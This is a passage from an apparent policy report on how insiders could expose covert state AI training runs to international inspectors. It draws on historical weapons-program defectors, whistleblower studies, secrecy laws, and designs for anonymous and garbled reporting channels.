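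He also had nobody to report to under the treaty, which has no inspectorate and refers complaints to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Britain and the United States protested privately in the spring of 1990. When Alibek brought the Soviet reply to the deputy foreign minister, Viktor Karpov, Karpov told him that "none of what is written here is true", according to the University of Maryland slides. Western leaders and officials raised the program as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev denied that it existed, although Leitenberg is certain from Soviet documents that Gorbachev knew about it.

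In January 1991 a small British and American team visited four sites over two weeks. Pasechnik had given the West a good idea of what to look for, but the Soviet managers had had plenty of time to clean up. Davis, who was on the team, told Frontline about a steel chamber at Obolensk, near Moscow, where the hosts said the lights didn't work. When a colleague handed Davis a flashlight, one of the hosts grabbed it too, and it took some minutes to persuade him to let go. Dents covered the inner door, as one would expect after tests with explosives, but the hosts said workmen had hammered the door to make it fit.

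The visit was part of an exchange, and the return visit contributed to another defection. Alibek was convinced that the United States still had a program when he toured former American weapons sites in late 1991, but he found them abandoned. In Frontline's *Dr. Kanatjan Alibekov*, which uses his original name, he says a general had threatened to fire subordinates on the tour if they found no evidence of an American program. Alibek reported that there was none, resigned within weeks, and defected to the United States in the fall of 1992.

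Alibek confirmed the core of Pasechnik's account, but some of his own later claims have not held up. Philip Russell, a retired army doctor who advised the US government on smallpox, told the Los Angeles Times (2007) that Alibek had solid firsthand knowledge of anthrax production but seemed "more fanciful than precise" about other threats. Leitenberg found no evidence for reports that the Soviet Union had germ warheads on long-range missiles.

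Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, publicly admitted the program in 1992 and promised to end it. That September Russia agreed to let British and American inspectors into its military laboratories, but its negotiators dragged out the talks until they collapsed in 1996. The three main laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg wrote in 2014. According to FAS, Russia now officially denies ever having had an offensive program and has made it a crime to reveal information about one.

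Pasechnik spent several years in a safe house and then lived openly in England, where he died of a stroke in 2001, aged 64. *UK poisonings leave Soviet defector's family in fear* reports that his son blames Russia's security services for the death, but nobody has proved they were involved. Alibek made a career in American biodefense.

### Russian nerve agents

Vil Mirzayanov was a chemist at a Moscow institute that developed nerve agents. In the late 1980s he had to make sure the institute leaked no traces that a foreign spy could detect, a job similar to that of the specialists who would fool monitoring equipment at a data center. The institute had been working on a new family of agents, the Novichoks, since the early 1970s. Diplomats were meanwhile negotiating a worldwide ban on chemical weapons, and their draft lists of chemicals didn't include the Novichoks.

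In October 1991, Mirzayanov published a newspaper article saying that the work was continuing. The institute dismissed him within a few months. In September 1992 he and another chemist, Lev Fyodorov, published a fuller account in a Moscow weekly, and the security service arrested him the next month. Prosecutors tried him in secret for revealing state secrets but dropped the case in March 1994, and he later moved to the United States.

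*Post Soviet Sakharovs* (2016) describes another prosecution, that of Vladimir Petrenko. As a young army officer in 1982, he volunteered to test a suit meant to protect soldiers from chemical weapons. He developed severe lung and liver problems. Russia prosecuted him for talking about research that was by then more than ten years old.

Confirming Mirzayanov's account took decades. In 2018 Britain identified a Novichok as the poison used on the former Russian double agent Sergei Skripal in the English city of Salisbury, and laboratories working for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which enforces the treaty banning such weapons, agreed. The treaty's member states added the Novichoks to their list of controlled chemicals in 2019, 27 years after Mirzayanov's fuller article.

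### Iraq and Iran

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and sent inspectors to check. Hussein Kamel, son-in-law of Iraq's dictator, Saddam Hussein, had run the weapons programs. According to Davis, Iraq had researched biological weapons since at least 1974 and expanded the work from 1984. It hid this work from the inspectors for four years. By July 1995, the inspectors had traced imports of far more bacterial growth medium than Iraq's hospitals could use, and Iraq admitted to producing germ agents but not to putting them in weapons.

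Kamel fled to Jordan in August 1995. Before the inspectors had interviewed him, Iraq led them to a chicken farm that held more than half a million pages of weapons documents and blamed him for hiding them. It also admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads. Iraq evidently expected Kamel to tell the inspectors everything and wanted to confess first. When they interviewed him, he said that Iraq had destroyed its weapons in 1991.

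American officials later cited Kamel's defection as proof that Iraq was hiding weapons, but left out his statement that the weapons had been destroyed. They also relied on false claims from a source known as Curveball. Search teams found no stockpiles after the 2003 invasion, which supported Kamel's account, but he was already dead. He had returned to Iraq in February 1996 after Saddam promised to pardon him, and members of his own clan killed him three days later with Saddam's approval.

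The National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, publicly revealed Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz at a press conference in Washington on August 14, 2002. The group said its information came from people inside Iran. Others believe Israeli intelligence supplied it, and American agencies may already have been watching the site. If there was an insider, nobody has publicly said who it was or what happened to them.

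The group had the location right but described Natanz as a plant for making reactor fuel. The mistake hardly mattered, because the IAEA could inspect the site without knowing who had first talked about it. In February 2003, its inspectors found about 160 assembled centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and underground halls with room for some 50,000. Iran argued that it hadn't yet been obliged to declare an unfinished plant. But the inspectors went on to a workshop in Tehran and established that Iran had tested centrifuges there with undeclared uranium, which did break its agreement with the IAEA.

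### How long exposure took

The table counts from the start of the secret work, or from 1975 for the Soviet biological program, when the treaty took effect.

| Program | Source and position | Whom they told | Years to exposure | What became of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German air force | Kreiser, an outside expert | A Berlin weekly | 4 (1925–1929) | Exile; his editor went to prison and later to the camps |
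| Israeli nuclear weapons | Vanunu, after losing his job | A British newspaper | About 28 (1958–1986) | Kidnapping, 18 years in prison |
| Soviet biological weapons | Pasechnik, by defecting | The British government | 14½ (1975–1989) | New life in Britain |
| Soviet biological weapons | Alibek, after resigning | The US government | 17 (1975–1992) | New life in the United States |
| Soviet and Russian nerve agents | Mirzayanov, at first while employed | Russian newspapers | About 20 (early 1970s–1991) | Dismissal, arrest, a failed trial, emigration |
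| Iraqi biological weapons | Kamel, by defecting | Jordan, then UN and IAEA inspectors | 11 (1984–1995) | Murder after returning home |
| Iranian enrichment | Unknown | The press, through an exile group | 17 (1985–2002) | Unknown |

Mirzayanov was the only one who spoke out while still in his job and living in his own country, and he soon lost the job. Pasechnik and Kamel kept their jobs until they fled. Vanunu and Alibek had left their jobs before they spoke out.

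Only Kamel is known to have told an international body. Most of the others had no such body to go to, so this is weak evidence that insiders avoid them. The Allied inspectors had left Germany, Israel had accepted no inspections at Dimona, the germ weapons treaty had no inspectorate, and the chemical weapons inspectorate didn't open until 1997.

The median time from a program's start to its exposure was about 16 years across the six programs. A covert training run could finish in two. If insiders in an AI project were as slow to come forward, their reports would usually arrive long after the forbidden model existed. Inspectors could then only try to find the copies and stop people from using them. The delay depends heavily on which starting date is used. Iran had been working on enrichment since 1985, but it had been building at Natanz for only about two years when the exile group named the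 site, and the plant wasn't yet running. A big construction project may be discovered sooner than the research behind it.

The list leaves out programs that nobody has exposed, and including them would make the typical delay longer. It also leaves out insiders who told an intelligence service that kept the information secret, and some of those reports may have come early. South Africa's program was nearly one of these missing cases. The country secretly built six nuclear bombs, and the project employed about 300 people when the government canceled it in 1989. Foreign governments had suspected something since 1977, when a Soviet satellite spotted a test site in the Kalahari Desert, but no insider had told the public about the bombs. South Africa dismantled them and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and the public learned of them only because President F. W. de Klerk announced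 their existence in March 1993.

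## Why would an insider report on their own country, and what stops them?

Most well-known whistleblowers acted at least partly out of conscience, and most of them suffered for it. Beri and Baker (2026) document both patterns in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, written to help governments design a reporting office for AI. Few of the people they studied faced the consequences that an AI engineer would face for exposing their own state's secret project.

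### What moved 30 whistleblowers

Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, an American support group. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. For each case, they usually spent 90 minutes to three hours on interviews and press reports, and filled in 58 fields about the person, the wrongdoing, the motives and the aftermath. They marked a field as unclear where the evidence was thin, so most results are ranges. In the table, the low figure counts only the clear cases and the high figure adds the unclear ones.

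| Motives | Share of cases | Deterrents | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscience | 87–100% | Fear of retaliation | 43–83% |
| A grudge | 33–63% | Social pressure | 47–77% |
| Money | 27% | Doubt that anyone would act | 40–83% |
| Protection or anonymity | 27–37% | Legal consequences | 17–60% |
| Status | 3–37% | Harm to the organization | 7–17% |

The motives overlap, and conscience was the only apparent one in between 7% and 37% of the 30 cases. The figure for money is hard to interpret because only four of the 30 insiders used a channel that could have paid them. An inspectorate should also expect many of its sources to be resentful, which doesn't make their reports false.

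Employers or others retaliated in 57–67% of the cases. At least 20% of the whistleblowers lost their jobs unjustly, and at least 13% received death threats. Reporting damaged 43–57% of the whistleblowers' careers and helped 17–30%.

At least two-thirds of the 30 whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. The typical 16 years for secret weapons programs is not directly comparable, because it is measured from the start of the program, before many of the staff knew the truth. Once people understand what they are part of, they may decide fairly quickly whether to report it.

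Half of them first told someone inside their organization, although at least 83% eventually told an outsider. Reporting internally first would be dangerous in a covert state project, because the complaint would warn the violator and identify the person who made it. An inspectorate would have to persuade insiders to come to it first.

Only 13% of the 30 sought anonymity. Beri and Baker attribute this partly to their sample, since stories that identify the insider are more likely to become famous. By contrast, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) has published 22 cases from AI and big technology companies, including 16 recent ones in which insiders spoke anonymously through journalists. One of these sources reported that OpenAI's security team had given a custom version of ChatGPT access to staff messages, emails and documents, and used it to work out which employees could have seen information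 that was leaked to the press.

The biggest weakness of the 30 cases is that they include only people who got their story out. The study leaves out people who gave up or never tried, so it can't show how often a troubled conscience leads to a report. The sample is also small and 73% American. It does include people who reported on their own state, since 43% of the cases involved government bodies and 20% intelligence agencies. But the published percentages combine them with people who reported on a bank or an aircraft maker.

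The finding about conscience has some outside support. Beri and Baker cite a study of 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers whose lawsuits could pay them 15–25% of the money recovered. The whistleblowers still named integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives. Half reported health problems caused by stress.

### What changes when the violator is the state

An employer can fire an engineer. A state can also imprison them, stop them from leaving, and question their parents.

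Loyalty to a country probably also deters people more than loyalty to an employer. Worry about harming the organization held back very few of the 30, but the engineer may expect a report to lead to sanctions, or even an attack on the data center, and may have friends who work there. They may also feel they are giving a rival an advantage.

That feeling is stronger if they believe the rival is cheating as well. Ken Alibek believed the Americans were cheating until he toured their abandoned sites. A treaty could make that belief harder to hold by giving lab staff the results of inspections in the other country, or by letting some of them join the inspections.

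Insiders in the United States and China would have an unusually good reason to doubt that anyone would act on their reports, because MIRI's draft treaty apparently lets either government veto an inspection of its own data center. An insider would need courage to risk prison for a report that their own government could suppress.

AI also makes insiders easier to catch. Mulligan (2026), in *Espionage in Our AI Future*, explains that security services used to need teams to follow a suspect, but software can now search camera footage and intercepted audio for suspicious encounters. Stored records can expose a meeting long after it happened. Mulligan, a RAND researcher and former CIA officer, is writing about spies, but a government could use the same tools against whistleblowers.

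Mulligan also thinks that many potential sources in AI feel conflicted about their work, and that some consider rivalry between countries trivial compared with the danger of AI itself. If so, they may be more willing to speak than weapons scientists were, but Mulligan offers no data on this. Mulligan recommends telling such people that only the United States can ensure that AI is developed safely, but an American engineer who believed that would have a reason to keep quiet about an American violation. An inspectorate would need an argument that works in both countries, such as that the treaty's limits also protect the engineer's own family.

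### Secrecy and treason law

On paper, American law punishes the disclosure of defense secrets harshly. Under the Espionage Act, someone who gives a foreign government national defense information, with reason to believe it will help that government, can be imprisoned for life or, in some cases, executed. Giving it to anyone else who isn't entitled to it can bring up to ten years in prison. The act has no exception for exposing a treaty violation. A 2009 executive order forbids officials to classify information to conceal lawbreaking, but an engineer who decides alone that something was improperly classified takes an enormous risk.

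Chinese law is broader and at least as harsh. Article 111 of the Criminal Law covers anyone who unlawfully supplies state secrets or "intelligence" to an organization or individual outside the country, which would include an international inspectorate. The usual sentence is five to ten years, rising to life in especially serious cases, and Article 113 allows the death penalty if the harm to the state is especially grave. State secrets can include scientific and technical matters. People in secret jobs need permission to travel abroad, and the restrictions continue for a time after they leave. Since 2023 the counter-espionage law has also covered unclassified documents and data that bear on "national security and interests".

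The maximum penalties are similar in the United States and China, but an American insider has more options before and after speaking. An American with classified evidence can lawfully take it to an inspector general or the intelligence committees of Congress, hire an independent lawyer, and hope for sympathetic press coverage. A Chinese engineer has no opposition party to approach, and the courts answer to the Communist Party. Reports are therefore much more likely to come from the American side. US officials could reasonably object that the channel would mainly expose American violations, and this may be the hardest political objection to answer.

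Under section 93 of Germany's criminal code, in a 2013 translation from the Federal Ministry of Justice, facts that violate an arms control agreement are not state secrets if Germany is hiding them from its treaty partners. But under section 97a, a whistleblower who gives such facts to a foreign power, and so seriously endangers Germany's security, still faces the same punishment as for treason, which ranges from one year in prison to life.

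Section 97b covers people who wrongly believe that a state secret hides a violation. They escape punishment only if they couldn't have avoided the mistake, meant to stop the violation, and used appropriate means, which normally requires going to a member of parliament first. Officials must also have gone to a superior. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil liberties group, criticizes a related doctrine from 1970 that makes officials exhaust internal channels before going public. Such rules make sense for ordinary complaints, but if the superior ordered the violation, reporting internally first gives the superior time to destroy the evidence.

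A state that wanted its insiders to use a treaty channel would have to declare that secrecy doesn't protect violations. It would also have to specify in law that the inspectorate isn't a foreign power, that insiders may report to it first, and that an honest mistake isn't a crime.

### The Huawei allegations

Insiders at Chinese labs do sometimes speak out. In July 2025, a self-described Huawei employee posted a long anonymous account on GitHub, a website for sharing code. According to AIWI's *INSIDE AI #16* (2025), the employee alleged that a Huawei team had repeatedly passed off competitors' finished models, first Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and then DeepSeek-V3, as its own Pangu models. The employee also said they had heard from colleagues that the team deliberately trained on bad data to remove traces of Qwen.

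The account followed a technical analysis by a group called HonestAGI, which compared the internal parameters of one Pangu model with those of a Qwen model. It found a correlation of 0.927, when similar comparisons usually give no more than 0.7. Huawei denied building the model on another company's but acknowledged drawing on open-source work, which it called common practice. Nobody has publicly confirmed who wrote the account.

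If the account is true, an insider recognized the kind of false claim about a model's origins that would matter under a treaty. Another Huawei team had struggled to train large models from scratch on the company's own Ascend chips, and the author resented the easier treatment of the team accused of copying. The author also hoped that Huawei's chips would one day match Nvidia's. The author was apparently a loyal employee, perhaps a patriotic one, who thought cheating was damaging something worth building.

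Exposing a state secret would be much harder than what the Huawei whistleblower did. The whistleblower accused Huawei, not the government, of wronging other Chinese companies, and did so publicly in Chinese without approaching a foreign body. A report to inspectors about a secret government training run could fall under Article 111. The Huawei case is decent evidence that Chinese engineers will expose dishonesty at work, but weak evidence that they would expose their government's secrets.

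### Rotblat's case for a duty to report

Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left the Manhattan Project and later won the Nobel Peace Prize, wanted to make reporting on one's own government a legal duty. In *Societal Verification* (1993), he argued that catching 90 to 95% of violations is good enough for ordinary weapons, but not once the world has given up nuclear weapons, when a state that hid even a few could blackmail everyone else. He wanted citizens to report the violations that inspectors miss. The treaty would require every party to make such reporting a right and a duty under its own law, so that someone who told an international authority about a violation would be obeying the law rather than betraying their country.

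Rotblat quotes a 1960 plan by the lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn that would have protected informants from punishment and offered them and their families asylum. Another early advocate, Lewis Bohn, wanted to make it a crime to conceal a violation, and to treat a government's failure to publicize that law as a major breach of the treaty. The publicity rule is useful because inspectors can easily check whether a lab's staff have heard of the law. But the criminal penalty might backfire unless the law forgave late reports, because someone who had kept quiet for a year would already be guilty and so have a new reason to stay quiet.

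Rotblat answered the charge of disloyalty by saying that people add loyalties as their communities grow. Citizens of a nation still care about their families, but the nation takes precedence because it gives everyone more security. He argued that people should now develop a loyalty to mankind, since nuclear war threatens the whole species. This argument applies to AI only for those who think AI is comparably dangerous, and AI researchers disagree about that far more than physicists disagree about what a hydrogen bomb does.

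Rotblat's answer on dictatorships is weaker. He argued that a dictatorship refusing the treaty would reveal its intentions and face sanctions, while one that joined would have to accept monitoring offices, and a few genuine reports would be enough to start an investigation. But a dictatorship can pass the required law and still arrest anyone who uses it. Rotblat also argued that the authority should ignore anonymous reports, to keep out hoaxes. In a country like China, that rule would exclude most of the people who might dare to write.

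States have shown little enthusiasm for a "Rotblat clause." Advocates proposed one during the negotiation of the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, but the negotiators didn't agree to it, according to *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (Al-Sayed, Glaser and Mian, 2023). The nuclear powers had stayed away from those talks, so even states without nuclear weapons were unwilling to accept the clause.

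Glaser and Mian helped to propose citizen monitoring, so they are sympathetic critics. Their report on a Princeton workshop raises the unresolved conflict between loyalty to one's state and loyalty to humanity, and warns that citizen monitoring has so far concentrated on countries the US government already distrusts. Pressure for openness can then look like a tool of the powerful and reduce trust. The criticism is aimed mainly at groups that study satellite images, but an AI inspectorate could face it too if it advertised for informants in China but relied on company declarations in California.

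### Would AI researchers do it?

Rotblat's evidence that people would report is a 1958 opinion poll in six democracies. In every country, at least half of respondents said they would report a secret attempt to make nuclear weapons. Overall, 84% of scientists and engineers said they would, against 69% of everyone else.

People risk nothing by telling a pollster that they would report a covert project. If 84% of the 300 people on such a project were as willing as the poll suggests, it would have almost no chance of staying secret. Yet only one of the several hundred people with full clearance in the Soviet germ weapons program defected in over 14 years. Soviet scientists lived under a dictatorship and the people polled didn't, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The poll is better evidence that citizens would accept a duty to report than that they would act on it.

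No one appears to have published a survey of AI researchers on whether they would report their own government to an international body. AIWI and Coventry University have been running an anonymous survey of staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta about what stops people from raising concerns and which channels they know of. The results should help explain what stops staff from reporting on their companies. But all six companies are American, and it would be very hard to run an honest survey on this subject in a Chinese lab.

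### What could make speaking easier

Professional norms might help people who are already uneasy. The biography *Joseph Rotblat* (2009) describes his belief in a Hippocratic oath for scientists, a pledge to use their talents to benefit humanity, and an essay in Physics World calls for a similar code of conduct. Baker and colleagues suggest more practical versions for AI, such as training, certification and tests of whether staff know the rules. They doubt that any of this would overcome a determined effort to select loyal staff and compartmentalize their work. Training would at least teach staff what the treaty bans, something Vladimir Pasechnik never learned at his Soviet institute.

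Baker and colleagues also suggest that political and industry leaders publicly call whistleblowing legitimate. Even a leader who had ordered a violation would readily say this. But if the American and Chinese presidents jointly declared that reporting a violation serves the country, an insider could quote them in court, and each government would do itself more harm by punishing anyone who had relied on the declaration.

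The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would have parties offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, issue them safe-conduct papers and coordinate their journey. It would also void any contract term that forbids a protected report. Scher and Thiergart also include asylum guarantees in their outline of a whistleblower program.

Asylum works best for someone who is already abroad with their family. For anyone else, the home state has to let the relatives go, and it is least likely to do so once it suspects a report. A treaty could address this by entitling all staff at declared labs to travel abroad once a year with their partner and children. Insiders could then leave before they spoke without drawing attention, and inspectors would notice if a government started refusing exit permits to one team. The government could still punish their parents and siblings. A neutral country would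 probably be a better refuge than the rival, because an engineer who fled from Beijing to Washington would look, and might feel, like a defector.

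## How could a report reach international inspectors safely?

An engineer who decides to report a violation may have to contact the inspectorate while the employer or the state is watching. The employer may own the engineer's laptop, and the state may read phone records, put cameras in the home and control travel. A channel that would protect a warehouse clerk at a chip supplier could therefore fail a researcher on the secret project. Baker and colleagues think anonymous websites may be enough for people under little surveillance, but want the most closely watched staff to be able to speak to inspectors in person.

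### What anonymous websites protect

Newspapers face a milder version of this problem. *Designing the next generation of SecureDrop* (2025) explains that even if a journalist is completely loyal to a source, the authorities can demand the journalist's call records from the phone company. SecureDrop is free software that news organizations use to receive documents. Its designers try to keep the newsroom from learning who the source is, so that it has nothing to reveal.

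The source connects through Tor, a network that passes encrypted traffic through several relays so that no single relay reveals both its origin and its destination. The site gives the source a seven-word codename for reading replies later. Journalists decrypt the documents on a computer that never goes online.

This protects the source from a raid on the newsroom, but much less from someone who is already watching the source. SecureDrop's *Threat Model*, written for an early version of the software, assumes that the source's own computer is free of malware. Whoever runs the local network can see that someone is using Tor, and can block it. A state that can observe all internet traffic may be able to link a source to a newsroom, or compare who has used Tor with who has read about SecureDrop. If only two of a lab's 300 researchers use Tor at home, investigators can focus on those two. SecureDrop's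 developers warn sources against using an employer's device, and acknowledge that no technical measure can prevent legal threats.

GlobaLeaks is a similar program that companies and activist groups can also use. GlobaLeaks' *Threat model* distinguishes anonymous users, who connect through Tor and take precautions, from confidential ones, who use an ordinary browser and whose internet address others may log. The software can't protect someone who has a surveillance device in their home or who submits information that only they could have had. The second is probably the greater danger for an AI insider. If only four people knew which racks ran a forbidden job on a certain night, the company could question all four even if the report was encrypted. The inspectorate could reduce this risk by asking for the month instead of the night, though inspectors would then have more records to check.

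Employees, contractors, shareholders and managers can all use the EU's online tool for reporting AI concerns (Pingen 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). The tool's inbox lets people answer follow-up questions without giving their names (European Commission, *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). An inspectorate would need a similar inbox, because a first message will often leave out the date or location that inspectors need.

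A website is also the only realistic way for most supply-chain employees to report to inspectors. Baker and colleagues note that the chipmaker TSMC and Amazon's cloud business each have around 100,000 employees, far too many for an inspectorate to meet in person.

### Sending everyone to the same building

Engineers didn't design Tor for people who work under video surveillance or on computers with hidden backdoors. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that staff speak to inspectors in a building that the Verifier guards. Someone who went there alone would attract suspicion, so the treaty would make the company send all the relevant staff in rotation. The visits would work roughly as follows:

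1. The company lists the staff whose work bears on its declarations. Inspectors compare the list with publications and social media, and check that each person knows what someone in that job should know.
2. The listed staff regularly visit an office near their workplace. Every visit lasts the same length of time, so a whistleblower doesn't stand out by staying longer.
3. Each visitor reads the company's declarations about their own work on a computer. A representative of each side supervises, but neither can see the screen or keyboard.
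4. The Verifier takes a hash of the files, to confirm that the company showed its staff the same declarations that it used for other checks.
5. The visitor can speak to an inspector in private, within the agreed limits on what a report may contain.

The two sides also agree in advance on what inspectors may ask. If an inspector presses for trade secrets, staff can tell the company afterwards.

Compulsory attendance matters because people may refuse a voluntary private meeting. In November 2002, UN Security Council Resolution 1441 gave weapons inspectors the right to interview Iraqis without government observers, and to take them and their families abroad for the interviews. Most of the scientists whom the inspectors approached before the war refused to be interviewed on those terms, some presumably because they feared that agreeing would look like disloyalty. Attending a meeting would not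 give that impression if everyone had to go.

The visits would need only a few rooms. Three hundred people making a half-hour visit every three months would take 600 hours a year, which one room could handle. All 5,000 or so technical staff at the top AI companies would take 10,000 hours, or about five rooms in use throughout the working year. But a quarterly visit could come too late. In the earlier example, 2,000 chips reached the draft treaty's limit in six days, so staff would also need a faster channel for urgent reports.

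The list of staff is the weakest part of the scheme. Baker and colleagues reply that if the company leaves people out or sends impostors, the other employees can tell the inspectors. That should work when the missing person is someone they work with, but not when a forbidden project is in a separate building and nobody on the list has ever met its staff.

### One answer per person

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes a version that reveals less. The Prover guarantees that a designated group knows the relevant facts, and each member travels regularly to a neutral facility. Ideally, each person would give only one yes-or-no answer, and the system would add up the answers before either side saw them. Large groups could use such a system over many days, with no results until the end.

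A single yes can't contain a trade secret, and if the system keeps only the total, a spy inside the inspectorate can't steal any names. But a yes doesn't tell inspectors where to look. The system could instead offer a short menu, such as the six violations in the earlier table plus "nothing to report". Choosing one of seven options still conveys less than three bits of information, and would tell inspectors whether to start with chip deliveries or safety tests.

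Harack and colleagues expect whistleblower schemes to work in fairly open settings, such as academic research in open societies, but not in secret government projects, where the state can choose loyal staff or threaten employees in advance.

### How an inspection can expose the person who reported

Adding up the answers hides who reported but not that someone did. If a lab's monthly total is normally zero and then rises to one, the lab knows it has a whistleblower. Keeping the total secret helps little if inspectors arrive the following week.

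The economists Chassang and Padró i Miquel analyze this problem in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*. Their model has a wrongdoer, a witness, and an authority that can intervene but needs the witness to tell it when. The wrongdoer can threaten to punish the witness if the authority intervenes. When the authority acts only on reports and responds to them too readily, every intervention proves that the witness talked, which makes the threat very effective. The witness stays silent, so the authority never intervenes and the wrongdoer never has to carry out the threat.

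Inspectors can make a visit weaker evidence of a report by also visiting sites that nobody has reported. Suppose a company thinks there is a 5% chance that someone will report it this year. If inspectors come only after reports, a visit raises that to 100%. If they also visit a random 20% of unreported sites, a visit raises it to only about 21%. If they then ignored one report in five, except at sites already due for a random visit, the figure would fall to about 18%. In this example, ignoring genuine reports would add little to the protection that random visits provide.

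Random visits can protect a source at declared data centers, where inspectors have a list to choose from, but not at a hidden site. If inspectors turn up at an unmarked warehouse, the state will ask who gave them the address. They could plausibly have found it through satellite images or electricity records, and the inspectorate could make that explanation more believable by first asking the utility about every large customer in the region. It could also visit several similar buildings as decoys, but those visits would count toward the draft treaty's limit of 20 challenge inspections per country each year.

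### Adding false answers on purpose

The inspectorate can apply the same idea to the answers, using what economists call hard garbling. A machine records every yes as a yes but also turns a random share of the noes into yeses, so anyone whose yes leaks can claim to have answered no.

Suppose 400 staff each answer once, and the machine changes each no to a yes with a probability of 10%. If nobody reports anything, the expected total is 400 × 0.1 = 40 yeses. The standard deviation, which measures how far the total usually is from 40, is the square root of 400 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 6. Each person who answers yes adds only 0.9 to the expected total, because a no from them would already have had a 10% chance of becoming a yes. The table assumes that inspectors investigate when the total reaches 52, two standard deviations above 40.

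| Staff who say yes | Expected total | Chance of an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 3% |
| 1 | 40.9 | 4% |
| 5 | 44.5 | 12% |
| 10 | 49 | 33% |
| 20 | 58 | 87% |

One honest report barely changes the total, which protects the person who makes it but means that inspectors will almost certainly miss it. Twenty honest reports would add 18 to the total, which would probably start an investigation. The method could therefore detect a violation that many staff are willing to report, but someone reporting alone would need the private conversation instead.

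Repeating the exercise every month helps if the machine keeps only totals. Five people who said yes every month would add about 54 yeses to the year's total, which has a standard deviation of about 21, so inspectors would probably notice. But if the machine also kept each person's answers, repetition would remove the protection, because the chance of the machine changing the same person's no to a yes 12 times in a row is one in a trillion.

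Inspectors could get a much clearer signal by fixing the number of false answers in advance. If the machine always picked exactly 40 people and recorded them all as yes, 20 reporters would give a total of about 58, with a standard deviation of only 1.3. But any total above 40 would prove that somebody had reported. *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) recommends considering fully random changes where retaliation or leaks are an especially serious concern, as they certainly are in a state's secret project.

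Their study is the best evidence that garbling makes people more willing to speak. They surveyed 2,245 workers by phone at two Bangladeshi clothing factories and asked whether their supervisors had threatened or harassed them. Some workers, chosen at random, answered directly. Others were told that the system would record one in five noes as a yes. After the researchers corrected for these false answers, they found that garbling increased reports of physical harassment almost fourfold from 1.5%, reports of sexual harassment by a similar factor from 1.8%, and reports of threats by 45% from 9.9%. Chatting with workers to build trust, or not asking which team they were on, had much weaker effects.

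These workers risked retaliation from a supervisor, not prison. The company's senior managers had also asked for the survey and wanted the answers. A government hiding a training run would not. The results suggest that deniability matters to frightened people, but they don't show that it would be enough for an engineer facing an espionage charge. Boudreau and colleagues also found that victims were usually isolated. On a team where one worker had reported sexual harassment, the chance that another had too was only 8%. If witnesses to a treaty violation are just as isolated, a method that needs 20 of them will rarely help.

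Garbling also requires both sides to trust the machine. The Prover will worry that it is rigged to add yeses that would justify inspections, and staff will worry that it records names. An older method avoids the machine by having each person roll a die in private and say yes if it shows certain numbers. Boudreau and colleagues point out that people often disobey and say no, because they don't want to incriminate anyone by chance. If a lab using the die method told all its staff to say no, the total would fall to zero and any yes would stand out. With hard garbling there would still be about 40 yeses, so the lab couldn't tell whether its staff had obeyed.

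*Secure Survey Design in Organizations* (2024) confirmed in laboratory experiments that hard garbling drew out more information than direct questions, although letting people randomize their own answers worked better than theory predicted. False accusations slightly but persistently distorted the estimates. An inspectorate would therefore do best to combine garbled surveys with private meetings. The surveys could show that many people think something is wrong, and the meetings would give individuals a chance to say what it is.

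### What the draft treaty promises

Article X of MIRI's draft treaty, in the version published by If Anyone Builds It, would have the inspectorate run secure, confidential channels where people could report anonymously. It would protect contractors, suppliers and officials as well as employees, along with relatives and close associates who help them or are at risk because of the report. The article would provide asylum and safe-conduct papers, void confidentiality clauses, and ban a long list of reprisals, including blacklisting, canceling a visa and restricting someone's movement. Mistreating a whistleblower or revealing a protected identity without authorization would violate the treaty.

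If the treaty made retaliation a violation, other governments could object to an arrest even if they couldn't yet prove that the forbidden project existed. But they would have to know that the arrested person had reported something, and the arresting government could claim that the arrest was for tax fraud. Whistleblowers who wanted other governments to object would probably have to let the inspectorate confirm that they had come forward.

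Two of the article's terms could put whistleblowers at risk. First, it requires each state to set up a domestic channel that works with the inspectorate's system. If messages passed through a national office, the accused government might read them first, so insiders should be able to bypass that office. Second, the article lets officials disclose a whistleblower's identity when "strictly necessary", but doesn't specify who decides or whether the whistleblower can refuse. Requiring the whistleblower's consent would be safer, even if that sometimes meant abandoning a case.

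Article X also depends on people being able to reach the channels, but it doesn't require states to send staff to private meetings. A state that monitors every device could honor the promise of an anonymous website while making the site too dangerous to use. Adding the rotating visits would correct this.

### How existing international bodies hear from insiders

The IAEA can learn from insiders indirectly. According to Krawec, the agency's software collects news reports, blog posts and social media entries twice a day and ranks them by relevance. Analysts then confirm or discard them. An insider could reach the agency by publishing an anonymous account like the self-described Huawei employee's, but anyone else could read it too. Krawec thinks independent researchers could build a similar database for AI without any government's permission. Such a database would be a useful stopgap while no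 treaty exists.

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives individuals less opportunity to report to inspectors. Only a member state can request a challenge inspection, so an insider has to persuade a government to request one. No state did so in the treaty's first 25 years. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons can interview staff at a site they visit, but representatives of the host state are present, and few people would reveal their government's secret in front of them.

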